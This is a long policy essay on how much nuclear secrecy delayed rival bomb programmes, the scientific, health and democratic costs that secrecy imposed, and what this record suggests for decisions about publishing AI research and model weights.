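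Secrecy does not appear to have delayed the hydrogen bomb for long. After its first atomic test, China took three years to test a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, the United States seven and France eight. The Americans kept the central idea secret throughout. Secrecy could have delayed France by several years, as Bethe argued to Ray Kidder during the *Progressive* case, but China moved too quickly for secrecy to have delayed it much.

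### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how well secrecy protected the design of a fission bomb by asking a few young physicists to design one from public sources. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment because analysts had begun to worry about an unknown "Nth" country that might follow France, which had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960. The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the experiment.

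The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory. The team had to produce a "credible" weapon design that would significantly affect a small country's foreign relations.

They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers and technical help on an unclassified basis. They had to avoid secret information, but they held full clearances because whatever they designed would be born secret. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the organizers feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal that they were on the right track.

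Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took almost three, with the final draft finished in December 1966 and a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Because the participants worked part-time and changed over, the total effort came to about three person-years. (They also chose a more difficult kind of bomb than they had to, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.)

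Dobson and Selden toured Washington giving secret briefings in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

The experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s secrecy added at most about three person-years to the design of a basic fission bomb. This is an upper limit because even someone who starts with good documents needs time to understand them. It applies only to physicists as able as these three. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since the three in the experiment were all in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists.

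The result is also weak evidence about secrecy in 1945. The participants knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, much of which the government had released or never controlled. They may also have learned something from living near a weapons laboratory. Their report has an appendix on possible security leaks at the laboratory and in print, but censors have removed the details.

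Nobody built the bomb, but by the report's own estimate, the design was a small part of the job. The plants for producing the material would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred workers. In the formula above, m was much larger than d.

### Skill that documents did not carry

Three good physicists could design a bomb on paper, but countries took years to build one, even with someone else's design. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this delay to tacit knowledge.

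Their first evidence is how much the original builders underestimated the work. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" might solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Los Alamos was planned for a few dozen scientists, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. One cause was incomplete knowledge of the nuclear physics. In 1944 the laboratory discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off far more neutrons on its own than expected, and it had to abandon its first plan for a plutonium bomb. But many of the hardest problems were practical, and came from making parts that nobody had made before.

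Livermore is a second case. Its staff could read Los Alamos documents, so secrecy was not an obstacle, but the two laboratories were on bad terms and rarely worked side by side. Livermore opened in September 1952, failed in its first two tests in 1953, and had its first success in March 1955. After one failure left the test tower standing, Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep before their rivals could photograph it. The comparison is imperfect because Livermore had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs.

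Pakistan is a better test if the reports about it are true. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed bomb design that had already worked in a test. Dennis, citing press reports, adds that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. One American official remarked that receiving a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and Pakistan still needed several years to master the design.

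The argument has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if documents are so inadequate. Most of the programmes had to produce their own material, so their length doesn't reveal how difficult the design was. And the American designers who told them that experience was indispensable had an interest in saying so, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. (The few designers who favoured a ban agreed with them about experience, however.)

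Skill can also disappear. By Dennis's account, American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote weapons scientists admitting that their documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy. Designers who had to recover lost skills would still know that the bomb was possible, and could buy computers and machine tools that the first builders lacked. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss of skill as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

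Tacit knowledge complicates any estimate of what secrecy achieved. If a newcomer has to spend two years learning to make a part, and no document could have taught him, then keeping documents secret didn't cause that delay. Keeping specialists apart can cause such a delay, because they teach these skills in person. The 1946 Act stopped American specialists from visiting British laboratories and showing their former colleagues how to do things, and that probably slowed Britain more than the loss of any report.

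### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge made secrecy about enrichment less useful. It separates isotopes by spinning uranium in gas form very fast, and a centrifuge plant can start small, whereas the wartime enrichment plants were enormous. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, had worked on the centrifuge in the Soviet Union as a prisoner after the Second World War. He rebuilt it largely from memory at the University of Virginia and described his work in an unclassified report in 1960. The American government then classified further centrifuge research and persuaded its allies to do the same.

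Soviet officials had let Zippe go without his papers, but they could not take back what he had learned. Western governments similarly could not withdraw his report once it was in print, though they could restrict later improvements.

Officials knew that the centrifuge was a danger. In a report for the Atomic Energy Commission, since published by the National Security Archive, the company Union Carbide found that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The company concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, though not quickly without foreign help.

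According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, R. Scott Kemp of MIT examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help.

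Accounts of his count differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", while the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins writes that 13 of 20 built enrichment facilities without outside help. On either count, about two-thirds succeeded. In a passage that Milan (2025) quotes in a blog post, Kemp says a plant that could supply one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. He estimates that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

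This is strong evidence that secrecy could not permanently keep centrifuges from a competent state, but weaker evidence that secrecy caused no delay. Kemp's countries might have succeeded sooner with open information. Most of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, so they were not necessarily in a hurry.

Classification did protect the better centrifuges. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, was founded the following year. By 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International, its machines were approaching a hundred times the output of the earliest models. That lead was valuable commercially but mattered much less for a bomb programme, because a government that wants a few weapons doesn't have to compete on price.

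A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for Urenco's Dutch side, took centrifuge technology to Pakistan, and from there it spread to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's theft suggests that secret designs were useful. But Wood and colleagues describe Iran as working with foreign blueprints for about 15 years, starting in 1987. A beginner might even do better with a simpler machine that its own workshops can make than with stolen plans for an industrial one.

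### Iraq and the management of bomb programmes

Iraq had many trained scientists and the money to buy equipment. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors examined its programme in detail and found that its scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly and successfully. To enrich uranium, Iraq had turned to the electromagnetic method, which the United States used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. American officials had declassified much of what they knew about the method, and the Iraqis used the released papers.

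Dennis writes that intelligence agencies apparently expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off rather than redo the Manhattan Project. The old method therefore had the advantage that few people were looking for it. This is the best argument for the 1997 reviewers' proposal to keep some obsolete technology secret, since a country without a better method may still want one that a superpower would find too expensive.

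Even so, Iraq had no bomb by 1991, after about 15 years of work. This was partly because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which pushed it towards the harder job of enriching uranium, and partly because governments intercepted some of the equipment it tried to buy. But MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a judgement that the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel" was its lack of skilled personnel. Iraq could take its enrichment method from the open literature, but it still needed skilled people to make the method work well.

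Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He cites Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose political and bureaucratic institutions held them back. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons, but Dennis found it entirely unclear who there could have used it.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that bad management was the main reason many bomb programmes were slow. He found that programmes that began after about 1970 generally took longer and failed more often than earlier ones, and he blamed leaders who interfered with their scientists and rewarded loyalty over professional judgement. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, the later programmes should have been faster, since they had far more open literature to work from. But they also faced stricter export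 controls, international inspections and sometimes air raids, so bad management is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Rough delays for each kind of knowledge

None of these cases gives a precise figure for the delay, but together they rule out some large claims. The estimates below are for a state that had decided to build a bomb and had competent physicists.

| Knowledge | Probable delay from secrecy | Main evidence |
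| --- | --- | --- |
| That a bomb is possible | None after August 1945 | Hiroshima |
| Which production methods work | A few months to perhaps two years | Chadwick's three months for the Smyth Report; the Soviet case |
| How to design a fission bomb | Up to three years of design work, and often no delay to the first bomb | The Nth Country Experiment; Holloway's estimate |
| The hydrogen bomb idea | Little for China, perhaps several years for France | Time from first atomic to first hydrogen test |
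| Practical skill | Little from secret documents, perhaps a year from keeping skilled people apart | Britain and Pakistan |
| The basic centrifuge | Perhaps a few years in the 1960s, little by the 1980s | Kemp's study |

Adding up the rows would overstate the delay, because countries worked on several of these problems at once and the same stolen papers often helped with more than one. For a capable industrial state, a total delay of one to three years fits the evidence best. It could be longer for a country with few specialists, but such a country would also be short of skill and good management, which publishing the secrets would not have supplied.

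The estimate also leaves out the possibility that secrecy may have delayed the decision to start a bomb program. The Soviet and French governments doubted that the bomb was worth an enormous effort until they saw that it worked. Hiroshima convinced Stalin, and Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build one. Neither explosion could have been kept secret for long.

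Even a two-year delay in the Soviet bomb could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but agreed in 1950, after the Soviet test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that without the spies the Korean War might have come later or not at all. The bomb was only part of Stalin's reason for agreeing, so the war might have happened anyway, but he would not have had that reason in 1950 if the Soviet test had come in 1951 or 1952.

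## What secrecy cost science, safety and democratic oversight

Whether a delay of one to three years in a rival's bomb was worthwhile depends partly on how much secrecy harmed the country that kept the secrets. Researchers could not build on work they weren't allowed to see. Patients, workers and people living near nuclear sites faced risks that nobody had told them about. Voters and most legislators had to leave large decisions to the few people who knew the facts.

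### Inventions under secrecy orders

Research that nobody did because an earlier result was secret leaves no record, so it is hard to count. The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimated some of it from wartime patents. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, with no right of appeal. It issued about 11,200 orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer, so his results concern wartime secrecy in general.

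Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same year and field. He instead used the fact that nearly all the remaining secrecy orders ended on one day, 30 November 1945. An application filed in 1940 could have been kept secret for five years, compared with only a few months for one filed in mid-1945. If secrecy slows later work, secret patents from 1940 should have done worse relative to open patents from the same year than secret patents from 1945 did.

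Gross found that later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite secret patents from 1945 than those from 1940, after allowing for differences between years and fields. This result is for secret patents belonging to firms without contracts from Vannevar Bush's wartime research office. Secrecy is the likely cause, because 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The gap was largest among patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy apparently delayed other inventors' use of the ideas but did not prevent it permanently.

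Firms with research contracts showed no effect. They may have differed from other firms because they could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. If so, the finding supports the arrangement Szilard and Breit wanted, in which physicists kept results out of print but showed them to one another.

To study commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. A typical edition contained about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, at least until 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms, though Gross can't be sure whether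 they stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents.

The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret, so the study doesn't show that they were a mistake. New terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. The study does show that even a few years of secrecy set back later invention, mostly outside the circle of government contractors. Nuclear research stayed secret for longer, but much of it was done within such a circle, so the loss there could have been larger or smaller.

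### The same research several times over

Secrecy also led governments to pay for research that others had already done, as Britain did when it repeated the Los Alamos experiments. Controlled fusion is a clearer example of waste, because its aim was to generate power. In the early 1950s American, British and Soviet physicists all worked in secret on the "pinch", in which the magnetic field of a strong electric current squeezes a hot gas. All of them found that the squeezed gas was unstable. Richard Post in California and Gersh Budker in Moscow independently invented the same alternative, the magnetic mirror.

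In 1952 Soviet physicists detected neutrons from a pinch and hoped that fusion had produced them, but found that an instability in the pinch was responsible. Igor Kurchatov described this in a lecture at Harwell in April 1956. Yet in January 1958 British physicists announced that neutrons from their Zeta machine probably came from fusion, and a few months later had to withdraw the claim. Openness therefore didn't guarantee that physicists would learn from one another's mistakes. Some duplication is also useful as an independent check, but only when physicists can compare their results.

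Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks secrecy has hurt the weapons laboratories. In a book that the blog Unredacted quotes, he writes that too much secrecy and compartmentalization has a "negative impact on nuclear weapons stewardship".

### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how the body retains and excretes it, to protect people who worked with it. Nobody expected the injections to help the patients, according to the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994. The committee thought it unlikely that the patients had agreed to the injections knowing this.

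In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, arguing that it revealed nothing the declassification guide protected. The new Atomic Energy Commission overruled him. The Advisory Committee found a memorandum of 28 February 1947 in which a declassification officer warned that the report could lead to a "devastating lawsuit".

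On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood made this reasoning a general instruction in a letter. He told officials not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents Secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes the text. Haywood also stated in the letter that further work of this kind was prohibited, according to a transcription in a blog post by Valtin (2012).

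That month the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, also set conditions for future experiments. The treatment had to offer some hope of benefit, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and was willing. Few researchers received these rules, but officials used them to decide which old experiments they could declassify, so the experiments that had broken the rules stayed secret. Doctors in California injected the last patient, Elmer Allen, that July. Two of them certified his consent, but the committee doubts that anyone told him he could not benefit.

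Secrecy hid the plutonium injections from the patients and their families until the 1970s, and even then officials misled some of them about the purpose of follow-up tests. But secrecy did not by itself cause the injections. In the 1940s doctors often experimented on patients without asking them, including in hospitals that had nothing to do with the bomb. The doctors who gave the injections may have had to conceal the word "plutonium", but they could have asked for consent without using it. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone.

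The fear of lawsuits affected more than these reports. According to Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994), the Commission's insurance division screened papers for anything that might encourage claims. Officials also tried to keep secret a study showing that the official limits had allowed government employees too much radiation. They feared it would have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees". This may have been worse for safety than hiding an experiment that was already over, since workers can't object to a limit they don't know is too high.

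### The Hanford release of 1949

Early on 3 December 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine-131 into the air. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting the gases that a Soviet plutonium plant would give off. To produce enough gas, the staff dissolved reactor fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the filters off. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so fuel cooled for 16 days contains about a thousand times as much of it as fuel cooled for 96.

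Bad weather kept the cloud over the area for several days. According to the Advisory Committee, readings on plants reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock to eat permanently. Nobody warned the people living nearby, and the release stayed secret until 1986.

The Air Force had a good reason to hide the purpose of the release, because Soviet officials might have learned to conceal their own gases. It may not have needed to hide the risk, since officials could perhaps have told farmers that Hanford would give off more radioactivity than usual without saying why. But a warning would have helped less than it seems, because scientists did not yet know that the main danger came from the milk of cows that ate contaminated grass.

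The committee judged the health risks from this release negligible compared with those from Hanford's other emissions. From 1944 to 1947 the plant had released about 80 times as much iodine in the rush to make plutonium, and the public didn't know about that either. Groves had refused to allow a practice evacuation because he thought it would destroy the project's security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as a government livestock expert to measure radioactivity in farm animals without their owners' knowledge. In the 1950s officials published no figures on contaminated fish in the Columbia River, partly because they feared bad publicity and partly because the figures might have revealed how much plutonium Hanford made.

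Wartime hurry and ignorance of the hazard caused most of the emissions, but secrecy hid them and kept people from protecting themselves. Secrecy also did lasting damage to trust. The committee expected many residents to reject a federally funded study of thyroid disease around Hanford whatever it found. The study later found no link between estimated dose and disease, and many residents did reject it. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed.

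### Fallout from the Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. The wind carried the fallout east over inhabited atolls. The people of Rongelap, about 100 miles away, waited roughly two days for evacuation. Many had nausea and itching skin.

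On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission announced that 236 islanders and 28 Americans had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity" during a "routine atomic test". It added that there were no burns and that all were reported well. Radiation burns take time to appear, so the statement about burns may have been true at the time, but within days many of the Rongelap people had burns and were losing their hair.

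The Commission could not keep the accident secret because the fallout had also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. On 31 March the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that the boat must have been inside the zone and that chemicals in the coral dust had caused the men's sores.

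The exposure resulted mainly from the mistaken forecast of the bomb's power and the decision not to evacuate the nearby atolls beforehand. Secrecy did more harm afterwards. Japanese doctors wanted to know what was in the ash, but the Commission withheld this medically useful information because it could reveal how the bomb worked. The ash had fallen on a fishing boat, so Japanese chemists were able to analyse it themselves, and within about a year physicists outside the government had deduced from their results how the bomb produced much of its energy.

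Americans also had to wait until February 1955, almost a year after the test, for the Commission to announce that fallout had endangered the lives of anyone who stayed without shelter in an area of about 7,000 square miles. Until then, city officials planning for a nuclear attack had no official figure for how far its fallout might reach.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had a fault that its designers knew about. Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they shut this one down by lowering all the rods at once. In this type of reactor, a length of graphite hung below each rod, with water beneath it. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so for a few seconds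 k, the number of further fissions each fission causes, could rise there instead of falling.

Tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl had shown in 1983 that inserting the control rods could raise the reactor's power. In a 1992 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers found that the designers had told other plants about the effect and promised to change the rods. They had not made the changes by 1986, and the precautions they recommended were never added to the operating instructions. The operators on the night of the accident did not know about the fault. They had brought the reactor into a state where it was dangerous, and the power surged when they pressed the emergency button.

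Secrecy was not the only cause of this accident. The designers did write to the plants, so part of the failure was neglect. Open countries have had similar failures. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio misunderstood a stuck valve, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that others could do the same. His warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made much the same mistake in 1979.

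The countries differed more in how outsiders could respond. A public commission explained the American failure within seven months. Soviet physicists and journalists could not discuss the fault in public, so they could not press the designers to correct the rods before 1986. After the accident, Soviet officials altered the rods but mostly blamed the operators, and the international advisers accepted much of the official account until 1992.

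Soviet silence after the Chernobyl explosion probably did more direct harm. The government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April 1986, after Sweden had detected the radioactivity. Many children in the region drank milk contaminated with iodine-131, a major cause of the more than 6,000 thyroid cancers that doctors had reported by 2005 among people exposed when young. The danger of contaminated milk was already well known, so a prompt warning could have prevented some of these cancers.

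### Deciding on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led Lewis Strauss, then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, to propose an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. On 30 October the eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, while the other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to make renouncing it conditional on what the Soviet Union did. Three of the five commissioners also opposed the effort.

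In Congress, the 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew about the debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and their chairman, Brien McMahon, argued strongly for it. The other 513 members of Congress had no official information. The public learned of the debate only because Senator Edwin Johnson, a committee member who wanted tighter secrecy, mentioned the "superbomb" on television on 1 November. Newspapers did not report his remark until more than two weeks later.

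Truman then sought advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. When they met on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and they said yes. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. That day he announced that work would continue on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

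The public could have debated the hydrogen bomb without learning technical secrets. People needed to know roughly how destructive it would be, what it was for and whether refusing to build it might persuade Moscow to do the same. The General Advisory Committee had recommended declassifying enough for a public statement on these matters. But voters could not read its report, which contained the official case against the bomb, until 1974.

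The Harvard president James Conant, who also sat on Oppenheimer's committee, had just chaired another group of officials that considered telling the public more about nuclear and other weapons. The group deadlocked that October. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the majority opposed releasing anything partly because there was no "public demand" for the information. This reasoning was circular, because people are unlikely to demand facts that they don't know exist.

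Because of secrecy, almost everyone outside the government heard the arguments about the hydrogen bomb only after Truman had decided to pursue it, when opponents had to ask him to reverse himself. Truman was an elected president, and he had heard opposing advice, since most of his expert advisers opposed an all-out effort. Public debate might not have changed his decision, because the Soviet atomic test had frightened many people and few members of Congress objected to the decision when he announced it. His advisers also had reason to fear that a debate would alert Moscow, though Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb.

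### Costs that nobody adds up

Senator Moynihan explained decisions like these by treating secrecy as a form of regulation, an argument he repeated in 1997 testimony posted by FAS. When an agency limits what a factory may discharge into a river, it normally publishes the proposed rule, and the owners can dispute its cost. A decision to classify also restricts what people can do, but the people it burdens may not know it exists, so they can't tell officials that the burden is too great. Moynihan drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that bureaucracies keep secrets partly because knowledge gives them power.

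The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Moynihan chaired, quoted Senator John Kerry on thousands of classified documents about missing American soldiers. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still mattered, and that officials had more often classified papers to hide "negative political information". The Haywood instruction shows the same motive in nuclear secrecy.

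Moynihan's theory puts most of the blame on officials. Aftergood objects in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the executive branch began most of the effort to reduce secrecy and that Congress opposed much of it. Congress ordered the page-by-page reviews of the late 1990s, which supports his objection.

Official figures cover some of the financial cost of secrecy. The Center for American Progress's *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy*, from about 2004, gives an official figure of $7.5 billion a year for protecting classified information, including guards, clearances and secure buildings. The government's estimate for 2017 was above $18 billion. Both figures cover secrets across the whole government, and the nuclear share is unknown.

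The 1998 Brookings Institution study *Atomic Audit* estimated that nuclear secrecy alone had cost about $3.1 billion in 1996 dollars since 1940, roughly 0.05% of its $5.8 trillion estimate for the entire American nuclear weapons programme. The figure is probably too low, because agencies rarely recorded the cost of secrecy separately. It also leaves out the kinds of loss that Gross studied, such as delays to inventions caused by Patent Office secrecy orders, because budgets don't record them.

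### What secrecy may have prevented

Defenders of secrecy can reply that its benefits are even harder to count than its costs. If a government gave up on a bomb because it couldn't find out how to make one, there may be no record of it. Representative Larry Combest, vice-chairman of Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, wrote in its *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that the government also has a moral obligation to protect its informants, at least as strong as the case for openness. If a closed file keeps an informant alive, that benefit also goes uncounted.

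This argument is stronger for bomb designs and informants than for most of the secrets that harmed people. Learning that a patient had not consented to an injection would not have helped a rival build a bomb sooner. The choice is harder when the same facts would have helped both the public and a rival, as with the composition of Bravo's fallout and the contamination of the Columbia River.

The other main defence is that some of these abuses broke existing rules, so better enforcement might have prevented them without more openness. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the agencies that carried out human radiation experiments violated even the rules of their own time. Some officials also improved the rules. From 1951 a presidential order limited ordinary classification to national security, and the Advisory Committee found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the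 existence of radiation research on human subjects.

But the committee found that officials continued to keep information secret for public relations reasons after 1951. They could tell researchers that a subject was unclassified and still ask them to keep it from the press. Enforcement usually depends on complaints, and a patient who had never heard of the Commission's 1947 consent rules could not complain when a doctor broke them.

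## The nuclear record and decisions on what AI research to publish

AI companies now have to decide, as physicists did in 1939 and 1940, whether to publish results that might help somebody do great harm. Supporters and opponents of secrecy both cite the nuclear record. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they disagree about secrecy. Ord, for example, argues that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos, so nobody should delay AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will leave time for it later. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

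### What a developer can withhold

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which learn by predicting text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve these predictions. A developer can withhold the weights, the training methods, its findings about what a model can do, or particular outputs.

| Item | How it spreads | Nearest nuclear comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
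| Model weights | Somebody copies a file | A working device, since the copy runs at once on suitable chips |
| Training methods | Papers, conversations, staff who change employers | The finding that graphite works as a moderator |
| Capability findings | One sentence in an announcement | Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb was possible |
| Dangerous outputs | One answer at a time, to whoever asks | A page of a weapon design |

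A company that keeps its model's weights private can still sell access over the internet and filter each request. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

A lab can withhold a model and still publish how it was made. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It published a paper on the model but released only a small version of the weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy with about $50,000 of computing. The staged release gave people some months to look for misuse, but it could not have kept such a model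 scarce for long, since the method was public.

Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with a far more capable model, Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company announced that the model could find severe security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but gave access only to selected organizations. By announcing this, Anthropic let defenders know what to prepare for, but also revealed to rivals that such a model was possible.

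### Whether a model can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI systems. If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, the answer may well be Restricted Data, even if the model worked it out from public sources, as Howard Morland did in 1979. They think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model.

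They also consider whether a model's weights could be born secret. If anyone can download the model and extract weapons information from it, the weights might have been Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. If the developer keeps the weights and can block answers that contain the information, perhaps only those answers are secret.

The argument about outputs follows easily from the Act's words "all data", but the one about weights is less certain. Nobody can read a bomb design in a file of weights without running the model, so a court might compare the file to an encrypted document. It might instead compare the model to a physics student who could work out a design if asked, and nobody claims that the student is Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, but researchers have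 no reliable way to separate those from the rest.

The government would also have to show that the developer had at least the "reason to believe" that the Act requires. As Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* ruling, Judge Warren more or less assumed this once he had decided the information was harmful. A prosecutor could cite warnings such as Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were getting substantially closer to real nuclear, biological and chemical risks. This would create a bad incentive, because a company that studied these dangers and published its findings would be easier to prosecute than one that did not study them.

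Like the Pennsylvania physicists of 1946, a careful developer cannot see the secret guide that lists what to avoid. Anthropic addressed this by working with the NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories. In August 2025 it announced that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The agency supplied indicators of risk, so Anthropic did not need the secrets. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

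That figure doesn't show how many alarms would be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million nuclear conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms. The classifier also works only where a developer runs it, so it offers no protection once somebody has downloaded a model.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also warn that the federal Act might override state laws on the same risk, such as parts of a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. They ask whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case,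 controls on materials, which Oppenheimer favoured, would matter more.

### Constitutional limits on classifying AI research

Most AI research has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and concludes that an agency would need new authority from Congress and that the First Amendment would be the main obstacle.

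One legal argument about publishing AI research relies partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The courts treated source code that people read and discuss as speech, but not code that only instructs a machine. On this reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody reads. The law would then give the most protection to the knowledge that spreads most easily. However, *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

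An order against publishing a research paper would be a prior restraint, and Mark and Scher think it would have to meet Justice Stewart's strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. In September 2025 they wrote that AI, unlike the bomb, had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of danger, but they mostly show what particular systems did, and a judge would still need to know what harm a particular paper would cause.

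A licensing system for releasing models would have better prospects. Mark and Scher think courts might accept one if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judges, and if the government had to justify each refusal. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from training terrorist groups without having to prove that an attack was imminent.

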